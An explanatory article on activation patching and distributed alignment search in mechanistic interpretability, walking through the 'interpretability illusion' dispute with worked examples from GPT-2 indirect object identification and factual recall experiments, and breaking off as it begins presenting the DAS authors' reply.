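# Whether structure found by interchange interventions in neural networks is real or illusory, and whether it matters

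## How interchange interventions are used to explain a network

In an interchange intervention, often called activation patching, researchers run a neural network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the value that part takes on a second input, let the computation continue, and see how the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out which algorithms trained networks carry out. Anyone who has a network's files can inspect every weight, but a person can't understand how the network gets from question to answer by looking at millions of weights. An explanation in human terms, such as "it finds the repeated name and predicts the other one", is a hypothesis about that process, and interchange interventions are a standard way to test it.

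Since 2023, researchers have disputed what a successful test establishes. Some argue that even when the output changes exactly as the explanation predicts, the structure behind the change may be a by-product of the intervention, of the search that found it, or of the freedom to choose what counts as a variable. The dispute depends on details of how these networks work and what a patch does to them.

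### Activations, the residual stream and the MLP block

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers, using the same weights for every input. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. A group of d activations forms a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, so we can describe the directions in which activations vary.

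Much of the dispute concerns GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector of 768 numbers called the residual stream. The vector starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so a component in layer 9 can use information added by a component in layer 7. Researchers usually describe the residual stream with the conventions of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

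The components that add to the residual stream are attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. At each token position, an attention head puts weight on certain earlier positions and copies information from them. An MLP block works within a single position. In GPT-2 Small, it expands the 768 numbers at that position into 3072 hidden activations, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by the down-projection matrix W_out to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream.

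W_out ignores part of its input. For example, a matrix that adds two numbers gives the same output if the first rises by 5 and the second falls by 5, so moving the input along the direction (1, −1) has no effect. In general, a matrix with 768 outputs can respond to at most 768 independent directions of its input. W_out has 3072 inputs, so it sends at least 3072 − 768 = 2304 independent directions to zero. These directions make up its nullspace, and the directions orthogonal to them make up its rowspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that the nullspace takes up at least three quarters of the hidden space. The hidden activations may still vary a good deal along nullspace directions from one input to the next, but this variation doesn't affect the output of W_out. Newer models such as Meta's Llama-3.1-8B have a somewhat different MLP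 block, but it also ends in a down-projection from a wider hidden layer.

### One intervention, step by step

Makelov and colleagues explain the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers want to know which component supplies the location. They run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, called the source input, and store the activations of one component, such as the output of an attention head. Then they run the model on the Colosseum sentence, called the base input, but replace that component's activations with the stored ones. The model computes everything downstream as usual. If it now outputs "Paris", the component evidently matters for recalling where landmarks are.

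This is whole-state patching, because it copies the component's entire state. The researcher chooses where to patch, and nothing else is selected or learned. The method is coarse because a head's output, and even more so the residual stream, may carry the landmark's location along with its age, the grammar of the sentence and much else, and the patch copies all of it.

A subspace patch moves less. In the simplest version the researchers pick one direction, a vector v of length 1, and copy only the part of the state that lies along it. Write p_source and p_base for the projections of the two states on v, that is, how far each state extends in that direction. Then

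patched state = base state + (p_source − p_base) v.

The new state matches the source along v and the base in every direction orthogonal to v. For example, if the base state is (1, 4), the source state is (3, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projections onto v are 3.8 for the base and 1.8 for the source. The patch therefore adds −2 times v to the base state, which gives (−0.2, 2.4). Neither input produced that state, and possibly no input would, in which case it is an off-distribution state. For a subspace of k dimensions, a matrix R with k orthogonal columns of length 1 replaces v, and the patched state is the base state plus R(Rᵀsource − Rᵀbase).

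### When a simpler model describes the network correctly

A changed output is evidence for an explanation only if the explanation predicted that change. In causal abstraction, researchers derive the prediction by writing the explanation as a small causal model with its own variables and intervening on that model. They then make the corresponding intervention on the network and compare the results.

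Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate interchange interventions with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) has an intermediate sum of 9. Replacing the base input's intermediate sum with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. If a location in the network holds the intermediate sum, then copying its activations from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) must produce 12. If the location held the final total instead, the output would be 15. In the older technique of probing, researchers train a classifier to read a quantity off the activations. Probing can't reliably make this distinction, because a quantity may be readable at a location that has no influence on the output.

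The standard test case is hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the correct output is true if the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal: (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). The obvious simple model has two middle variables:

Y1 = (x1 = x2), Y2 = (x3 = x4), output = (Y1 = Y2).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, work through an interchange intervention with the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Y1 is true and Y2 is false for the base, while Y1 is false and Y2 is true for the source, so the output is false for both. Replacing the base's value of Y1 with the source's makes Y1 false and leaves Y2 false. The two now agree, so the output is true. This pair makes a demanding test because the predicted output differs from the output for either input. Copying an entire layer of the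 network from the source would just reproduce the source's output, false. To get true, a patch has to copy whatever corresponds to Y1 without changing whatever corresponds to Y2.

For the definition, call the network L and the simple model H. An alignment assigns to each variable of H some part of the network's state, and an alignment map τ translates values of that part into values of the variable (into true or false for Y1, for instance). H is a causal abstraction of L under this alignment if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a counterpart in H,

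τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

The simple model is an abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result. The first is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome. The second is to translate the input and the intervention, then run the simple model. In a small network, researchers can check every case. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairings of a base with a source. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand in which four neurons of the first hidden layer serve as the simple model's variable Y1 and four as Y2. They ran all the interventions and confirmed that the simple model is an abstraction of the network.

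The same network can satisfy the equation under one alignment map and fail it under another, so whether the relation holds depends on which maps researchers allow. A later section covers the case where they allow any map. Geiger and colleagues also limit the interventions by leaving τ undefined for intermediate values that no input produces, so only values from actual runs count. This restricts each part of the state separately, so parts taken from different runs may still form a combination that the network would never reach by itself.

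### From neurons to subspaces

Early work on causal abstraction looked for variables in separate groups of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show how this can fail. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for every input. Suppose the first neuron holds p. Then, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first neuron's base value with its source value should make the output true. But the first neuron is 0.60 on the source and the second is 0.94 on the base, so the sum is 1.54 and the output is false. The network does represent p, but along a direction that matches neither neuron. Rotating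 the hidden state back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p and the second exactly q. Exchanging the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives the hidden state for (1, 1), whose sum is 1.88, so the output is true.

The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the strong claim that this is true of all features from the weak claim that it is true of some. The strong claim has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week and the months of the year, which language models place on circles. The weak claim is hard to refute, and perhaps for that reason a substantial share of the literature uses it as a working assumption to justify linear tools. Whether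 a feature appears to be linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

Some direct evidence supports analyzing networks in terms of subspaces. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that early layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them from there. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split activations into more interpretable units. Some of the move away from neurons may therefore have been premature.

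### Distributed alignment search

In the toy network one can see the right rotation by looking at the weights. In a real one somebody has to find it, and there are infinitely many candidates. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds it by gradient descent. The researchers first fix a simple model, a place in the network and the number of dimensions that each variable is to occupy. They freeze the network's weights. Then, for many pairs of base and source inputs, they do the following:

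1. Run both inputs up to the chosen place and rotate both states with the same matrix.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source.
3. Rotate back, finish the run, and compare the output with what the simple model predicts for that exchange.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the mismatch shrinks.

DAS training changes only the rotation. *Boundless DAS*, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions a variable needs, which the original method leaves to trial and error. In both versions, researchers first propose an algorithm and then search the network for it, an order that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The rotation is trained to produce the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts, so DAS looks for a subspace through which the network can be made to behave that way. The training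 objective has no term for whether the network ordinarily uses that subspace.

The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the simple model predicts. An IIA of 1 on all possible interventions means that the abstraction holds exactly, at least for outputs. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, where guessing scores 0.5. They found a rotation of the first layer that scored 1.00 for the model with both Y1 and Y2. The best alignment with groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 0.60, and the neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. In the third layer, no rotation did much better than chance, presumably because the network had already merged the two relations into an answer.

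Even a perfect score may not show what a subspace contains. The same paper's second experiment used a BERT language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs in a single word. DAS found a subspace for "the first word entails the second", again with an IIA of 1.00. The researchers then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and could split it almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The subspace held the identities of both words, and a later layer could still work out the relation between them. The equality subspaces did not split this way. When the researchers looked for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for Y1, the score stayed at about 0.51.

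Researchers still use DAS much as its inventors did, but on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". In one test, the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April". If the patched subspace carries the starting month, the model should answer "December". The IIA for the starting month exceeded 95 per cent just before the MLP block of layer 18 and fell by about 80 points just after it, where a subspace for the answer appeared. The researchers infer that the block takes in the month and the number and outputs their sum. Patching at successive layers in this way suggests where each step of a computation happens, but the conclusions are only as reliable as the subspaces used.

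### The indirect object identification circuit

The dispute over those subspaces began with indirect object identification (IOI), a task for which a detailed account of the network already existed. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John got to the shop, John handed some milk to", and has to continue it with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 Small 100,000 such sentences. The right name had a higher logit than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of them. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

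They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They worked backwards from the output, patching the paths between components to see which heads affected which. In the main part of the circuit, *Duplicate Token Heads* at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before. *Induction Heads*, with the help of *Previous Token Heads*, produce the same signal by another route. At the last word of the prompt, four *S-Inhibition Heads* in layers 7 and 8 (S for the subject, John) read this signal and pass it on through the residual stream. *Name Mover Heads* in layers 9 and 10 attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy whichever one they attend to. The signal turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

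The two remaining classes fit this explanation less well. *Negative Name Mover Heads* make the right answer less likely, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes. *Backup Name Mover Heads* do not normally move the name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled every Name Mover Head at once, the logit gap shrank by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads started moving the name instead. They had expected the behaviour to collapse.

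The circuit keeps 87 per cent of the full model's logit gap when everything outside it is disabled. This is good but incomplete evidence. A search found combinations of heads whose removal exposed a large difference between the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues also left the MLP blocks mostly unexamined. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

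The S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit send two kinds of information, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and position has the greater effect. Position has only two values, since the repeated name comes either first or second, so a single direction could plausibly carry it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for that direction in two places between the S-Inhibition and the Name Mover Heads, the residual stream after layer 8 and the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP block. The earlier analysis had found no significant role for that MLP block. IOI is still used as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and new findings can be compared with an existing circuit.

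### Two questions in one dispute

Even when patching a subspace changes the output as predicted, the subspace may not be part of the network's own computation. Critics point out that the patch may combine a direction that has no effect downstream with one that is barely active on ordinary inputs, or that the alignment map may be flexible enough to fit any algorithm. These doubts apply to current work as much as to work on GPT-2 Small. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested three explanations of how language models choose a pronoun for a person mentioned earlier: the model retrieves the pronoun that the text gave that person, repeats the most recent pronoun, or follows the stereotype of the person's occupation. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each, with IIAs of 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers conclude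 that the mechanisms coexist and compete, and a mixture of all three predicts 91 to 99.5 per cent of the models' choices. A sceptic would want to know how often the method finds a subspace for a mechanism that is absent.

Whether it matters if the structure is real or illusory may depend on what it is used for. An engineer who wants to change a model's output needs a patch that works, and a pathway that was inactive until the patch activated it may be good enough. Someone who wants to monitor a model during ordinary use has more of a problem, because a direction that hardly varies on ordinary inputs provides little information. What an explanation requires is less clear, and people who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about it.

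## The case that some found structure is an illusion

Researchers who patch a subspace usually want to change the network's behaviour in a predictable way and to learn where some feature is represented. In November 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that a patch can achieve the first goal without the second. It may produce the output that the hypothesis predicts by activating a normally inactive pathway, in a component that takes no part in the task. They call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject subspace patching, and the same paper describes a patch that they accept as finding a real feature. They published a shorter version at the ICLR conference in 2024 with Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, as a co-author, so the method's critics and defenders overlap.

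### How two inert directions make a working patch

Patching along a direction v changes the output as intended only if v meets two conditions. The source and base states must differ along v, or the patch changes nothing, and the rest of the network must respond to changes along v. A direction that represents a feature the network uses meets both conditions, but so can a combination of two directions that each meet only one.

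One ingredient is a disconnected direction, along which the state's value has no effect on the output for any input. In an MLP block, every direction in the nullspace of W_out is disconnected. The other ingredient is a dormant direction. Replacing the state's value along it with the value from another ordinary input almost never changes the output much, but some value that ordinary inputs don't produce would change it substantially. Dormancy depends on the set of inputs, so a direction can be dormant on IOI sentences but active on other text.

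Call the disconnected direction d and the dormant direction m, both of length 1 and orthogonal to each other, and let v = (d + m)/√2. Suppose that the source state exceeds the base state by δ along d, and that the two states are equal along m. Their projections on v then differ by δ/√2, so the patch adds

(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) d + (δ/2) m

to the base state. If this is the hidden state of an MLP block, W_out sends the d term to zero, and the block's output changes by

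(δ/2) W_out m.

The difference along d sets the size of the step, and half of that step goes along m, the direction the rest of the network responds to. Patching along d alone would change the state but not the output, and patching along m alone would change neither. Patching both as a two-dimensional subspace wouldn't change the output either, because each direction would receive its own value from the source.

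For example, suppose the base state has the value 1 along d, the source state has −1, and both have 0 along m. The patch moves the base state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The patched state is halfway between the two inputs along d and has a value along m that neither input produces. If the value along m is 0 on all ordinary inputs, the patched state is off-distribution.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a minimal version of the construction. The state has two coordinates. Changing the input changes only the first, by 1, and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole state therefore has no effect on the output, but patching along the direction halfway between the two axes changes it by 1/2.

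If v makes an angle α with d, the patch moves the state along m by δ cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the direction with the strongest effect should therefore find a roughly equal mixture of d and m, and researchers can check whether it does.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate all this with a network that returns its input unchanged. It has three hidden neurons, input weights w1 = (1, 0, 1) and output weights w2 = (0, 2, 1). An input x gives the hidden state (x, 0, x) and the output 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. The first neuron varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. With the base input 1 and the source input 5, the possible patches give these results:

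| What the patch copies | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projections on the patched direction are 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the base, so the patch adds their difference, 4/√2, times (1, 1, 0)/√2, which is (2, 2, 0). The third neuron still holds the base's value, 1, and the second neuron contributes the other 4 to the output. For any base input x and source input x′, the patched output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′, the same as copying the third neuron would give. Interchange intervention accuracy would be perfect in both cases, so no test based only on outputs could distinguish the two directions.

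The toy network shows that the arithmetic works, but it doesn't show which direction should count as real, because rotating the hidden layer can reverse the directions' roles, as the next section explains. The case for an illusion therefore depends on networks where researchers have other evidence of what each part does.

### Two directions in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads. They searched the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP block and, separately, the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token of the prompt. They trained each direction on several hundred pairs of prompts. Half of the pairs used the same two names in both prompts, and half used four different names, so a direction that merely copied a particular name would do badly. Training rewarded a high logit for the name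 that would be correct if the position came from the source prompt, relative to the logit for the other name. They tested each direction on names, objects, places and a sentence template that had not appeared in training.

In the test, the two prompts differ only in the order of the names. For example, the base might start with "Then, Mary and John went to the store" and the source with "Then, John and Mary went to the store". Both continue with "John gave a book to", so the right answer is "Mary" both times. The S-Inhibition Heads steer attention away from the position of the repeated name, which is second in the base and first in the source. If a patch successfully transfers the source's position signal to the base, the model should attend less to the first name, "Mary", and wrongly answer "John".

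The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD). The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one, and

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference with the patch) / (logit difference without it).

The unpatched difference averages about 3.3 on the test sentences. A patch that reduced it from 3.3 to 1.76 would have an FLDD of 46.7 per cent. At 0 per cent the patch has not changed the difference, at 100 per cent the model gives both names the same probability, and above 100 per cent it gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A negative value means the patch has increased the difference in favour of the right name.

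Makelov and colleagues also report how often patching flipped the prediction, but they consider FLDD more informative for a single component. Four heads write the position signal and three others are its main readers, so patching one component may have a considerable effect without changing the answer. If three components each shifted the logit difference by half, together they would be enough to flip the answer.

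They also patched the two parts of each learned direction separately. For the MLP direction, the nullspace part is the part that W_out maps to zero, and the rowspace part is the rest. The residual stream needs a different definition, given below.

| What the patch copies | MLP block, FLDD | MLP block, flipped | Residual stream, FLDD | Residual stream, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
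| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its rowspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The learned MLP direction looks like a substantial part of the mechanism when judged by its score alone. But when the researchers copied the block's whole hidden state from the source, the model became slightly more confident in the right answer. If the block ordinarily passed on the position signal, this patch should have pushed the model towards the wrong name. The construction above explains how both results can hold. Patching the whole state sets the disconnected part and the dormant part to their source values. The disconnected part has no effect on the output, and the dormant part's source value is almost the same as its base value.

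The rowspace patch tests where the direction's effect comes from by removing the nullspace part. That part can't influence the output by itself, so its score of 0 per cent only confirms that the calculation is right. Removing it cut the FLDD from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. The drop should have been small if the part that W_out can read already differed enough between the two prompts. Most of the effect therefore depended on variation in a part of the state that nothing downstream could read. The readable part appears to be only approximately dormant, since 13.5 per cent remained. Critics dispute the rowspace test for reasons given in the next section.

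Other measurements fit the same account. The nullspace part of the direction has a length of about 0.65 and the rowspace part about 0.75, close to the equal mixture the derivation predicts. Activations along the nullspace part separate the two name orders much more clearly than activations along the rowspace part.

Makelov and colleagues also measured how much the MLP block writes to the direction that steers the Name Mover Heads' attention. Ordinarily this amount hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it differs strongly between the two orders, with the opposite sign. This seems to me the most direct evidence for a dormant pathway, because it doesn't depend on how one splits the learned direction.

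### Why the residual direction passes

Makelov and colleagues accept the direction they found in the residual stream as a faithful representation of position, partly because a different method produced a similar direction. They calculated which direction most strongly shifts the Name Mover Heads' attention from one name to the other, averaged over many sentences. This gradient direction comes from the heads' attention scores, without any patching or training on the model's answers. Patching along it gave an FLDD of 111.5 per cent and flipped 45.1 per cent of predictions. The gradient direction's cosine similarity with the DAS direction was about 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions in a space of this size.

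The rowspace test has to be adapted here because every direction in the residual stream after layer 8 is visible to some later component. The researchers therefore used the query matrices of the three main Name Mover Heads, which determine what these heads attend to. Together the matrices read 192 of the 768 dimensions, and the researchers treated the other 576 as the nullspace. A random direction would have about half its length in the part that the heads read, compared with 91 per cent for the DAS direction and 98 per cent for the gradient direction. Removing the nullspace part lowered the DAS direction's FLDD only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

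The direction is also active in ordinary runs. Activations along it clearly separate the two name orders, and the S-Inhibition Heads are the only heads or MLP blocks whose output along it depends on the order. So the known senders write to this direction and the known receivers read from it.

A more general reason is that the residual stream is a bottleneck. Everything that earlier layers contribute at the last token passes through it, so the position signal from earlier components cannot bypass a patched state there. An MLP block is a side branch, so the signal can travel past it while a patch creates a second signal inside it.

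This is a strong case for the residual direction, although it takes the earlier circuit analysis as given. If the test had included the query matrices of all later heads, it could not have ruled out any direction, because together those heads read every direction. The residual direction also has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7 against 123.6 per cent, so a part having a larger effect than the whole is not enough to identify an illusion. A later section examines where such excesses come from. The MLP block differs in that copying its whole state doesn't shift the answer the intended way at all.

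### Larger subspaces and random weights

One could object that the MLP block represents position in many dimensions, which a single direction captures badly. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated the search with 100-dimensional subspaces. The FLDD rose to 62 per cent in the MLP block and 190 per cent in the residual stream. They then split each of the 100 directions into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace containing these parts.

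In the residual stream, the larger subspace worked at least as well as the original one, with an FLDD of 200 per cent. In the MLP block, the FLDD fell to 17 per cent, even though the larger subspace includes everything in the original. The disconnected and dormant parts could now each take their own source values, so variation in one no longer moved the state along the other. The block's apparent signal thus depended on patching the two kinds of direction in fixed combinations, even with 100 dimensions available.

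Overfitting could be another explanation, since DAS has many candidate directions to choose from. The main results come from new sentences, so the direction wasn't just fitted to particular prompts. DAS did overfit when it was trained on sentences with only two names, scoring much higher on the training sentences than on the full test set. Even then, it didn't find equally good directions in every layer. The effect was largest around layer 8, between the heads that write the position signal and those that use it.

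An experiment with random weights suggests that the location matters more than what the MLP block has learned. The researchers generated a random MLP block and scaled its weights so that its outputs were about as large as the real block's. They left the real block in place because replacing it might have made the model produce nonsense. They fed the random block the same input, trained a DAS direction in its hidden activations, and added to the real block's output only the change that the patch caused in the random block's output.

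The direction DAS found in the random block produced a larger drop in the logit difference than the direction in the trained block. The random block had not been trained to represent the position of names, but it received a residual stream that already contained this information, and its output could reach the heads that use it. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that DAS discovers what a component has learned, because the search succeeded in a block that had learned nothing. The evidence that the trained block ignores position comes from the whole-state patch and from what that block writes in ordinary runs, since the random-block result doesn't prove it.

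### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

IOI is a narrow task, so Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in factual recall. They used GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40 pairs of facts that it recalled correctly, covering eight relations such as where a landmark is. For each pair, they patched hidden MLP activations from the last token of one subject into the last token of the other. For example, they patched from the source prompt "The Colosseum is in" into the base prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" to try to make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Paris".

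Patching along the directions DAS found often changed the recalled fact. Patching only their rowspace part removed the effect, and copying the whole hidden state of the MLP block barely changed the logits of the two answers. The pattern was the same as in IOI, but clearer.

The difference between the two subjects' activations also aligned more closely with the nullspace part of the learned direction (cosine similarity of about 0.9) than with the rowspace part (about 0.4). The rowspace part was therefore dormant only relative to the nullspace part, as in the IOI experiment.

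These results show that patching an MLP block can change a model's answer even when the block as a whole contributes little to the difference between the two facts. They are less informative about general features than the IOI results, because a direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" only has to work for one pair of landmarks, while a direction for name order must work across new names and sentences. The same mathematics connects such patches to methods for editing facts in a model's weights, which a later section discusses.

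### Why unused MLP blocks should contain such directions

Two examples don't show that the problem is common, but Makelov and colleagues expect it wherever an MLP block lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Their argument would apply to almost any transformer.

The argument assumes that some feature of the text has two possible values, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second. An earlier component writes this feature to a direction r in the residual stream, and a later component reads it from there. In every layer between the two components, the projection on r separates the two kinds of text, and changing the projection has the same effect on the output as changing the feature in the text. Between the two components there is also an MLP block that the network doesn't use for the task.

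The block then has a direction that could affect the output. W_out has full rank, so its output can point in any direction of the residual stream. Some hidden direction u therefore satisfies W_out u = r, and moving the hidden activations along u writes to exactly the direction that the later component reads. Because the network doesn't use the block for this task, the activations along u shouldn't depend much on the feature, so u is dormant.

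The block should also have a disconnected direction that varies with the feature. The feature is present in the residual stream that enters the block, and the first step inside the block is approximately linear and preserves it. The nonlinear function that follows could destroy it, but the nullspace of W_out takes up most of the hidden layer, so there are many directions in which the feature could survive. If the two kinds of text remain distinguishable along any of them, the block contains both required directions, and DAS can combine them.

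Makelov and colleagues tested the uncertain step in GPT-2 Small. Using activations from web text, they compared the geometry of the hidden activations before the nonlinear function with the geometry of their nullspace part after it. A linear relationship accounted for at least about 80 per cent of the variation in every layer but the first. They also proved that if this step preserved the geometry exactly, apart from scale, any two groups that were linearly separable before it would remain so after it.

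In another test, they either added a random vector to the residual stream or subtracted it, then trained a classifier to tell which they had done from the hidden activations. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time when the vector was a thousandth as long as a typical residual vector, and 99.6 per cent of the time when it was a tenth as long. An MLP block evidently carries a lot of information about its input, whether or not the network uses it there.

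Prior circuit analyses suggest that the situation is common. Most find that a task depends on a few components several layers apart, with many MLP blocks in between that contribute little. The random-weight experiment also supports the argument, because the argument requires only that the weights are full rank and that enough information survives.

The argument has limits, and Makelov and colleagues themselves call it informal. The proof assumes that the geometry survives exactly, but in the measurements it survives only approximately. The argument also shows that a suitable direction probably exists, but not how strong its effect will be. A weak effect would mislead fewer people. The argument also assumes that the MLP block is unused. Researchers usually infer this from whole-state patches, and someone who trusts subspace patches more could reject the inference.

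### No agreed definition of the true explanation

Calling an explanation an illusion requires some idea of the true explanation. Makelov and colleagues admit that they don't have a definition of a true explanation, and that giving one is conceptually difficult. Their results also fit another description, in which the MLP block contains two subspaces that both carry information about position and whose effects normally cancel. A later section considers whether such subspaces would count as part of the mechanism.

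They prefer their own description because it seems more plausible to them. The direction's existence follows from the residual stream and some linear algebra, and hardly depends on what the block learned. It also seems unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly. And if the argument about unused blocks is right, every MLP block between two communicating components will appear to carry the feature. Some of them may really carry it, but it would be surprising if all of them did. This last point is better evidence that some of the directions are illusory than that any particular one is.

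Their description also assumes that attention heads and MLP blocks are meaningful units. If researchers may mix activations from different components and redraw the boundaries, it is much harder to say that the MLP direction is the illusory one. Makelov and colleagues respond that heads tend to do most of the manipulation of names and other text in the prompt, while MLP blocks are more involved in recalling facts. Explanations that keep to these boundaries are therefore likely to be simpler. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it is an empirical generalisation about circuits and doesn't follow from the definition of a disconnected or dormant direction.

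Their practical advice depends less on the answers to these questions. They recommend searching for subspaces in bottlenecks, especially the residual stream, and testing any subspace with evidence beyond its effect on the output. In the IOI case, that meant checking which components write to the direction, which ones read it, and whether it varies in ordinary runs.

### What later work has kept

The experiments date from 2023 and used two small models, GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters and GPT-2 XL. Later researchers have kept the central warning and made it more general. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but influences behaviour under an intervention. The term covers dormant directions in an MLP block as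 well as pathways that a patch activates in later layers.

Some researchers have also followed the advice. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) presents a method that patches in the residual stream and chooses the subspaces that depend least on each other, rather than those with the largest effect. The paper argues that this should avoid the illusion because, in the two-dimensional example, the misleading direction and its orthogonal complement depend strongly on each other.

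*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how readily DAS uses hidden pathways when they exist. The researchers added artificial pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which patches depended on them. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", DAS trained with the pathways present relied on them heavily. Three of the four kinds of pathway each supplied more than half of the decision margin in 81 to 100 per cent of successful patches. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share of such patches was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2 Small but reached 76 per cent in the largest model. So a search that rewards only the output will often use a hidden pathway if one is easier to use than the network's own mechanism.

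It is less clear how often unmodified models contain such pathways. Liu and Chen checked whether successful patches depended on neurons leaving their usual ranges in later layers. For standard interventions, including DAS, this happened in at most 0.8 per cent of cases. The same check detected 80 to 94 per cent of planted cases in which individual neurons behaved unusually, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. The check could therefore miss pathways of the second kind even if they were common.

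These patches were all in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions, so the low figure doesn't test their prediction about the hidden activations of MLP blocks. The planted pathways do show a gap in the bottleneck argument, because even though the normal signal can't bypass a patched residual stream state, that state can still activate an idle pathway in a later layer.

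## The case that such structure is a real discovery

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who invented DAS, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept the arithmetic behind the MLP direction and even expect such directions to be common, but they object to calling them illusions. They think these directions are facts about how the network represents information, and that a good method should find them.

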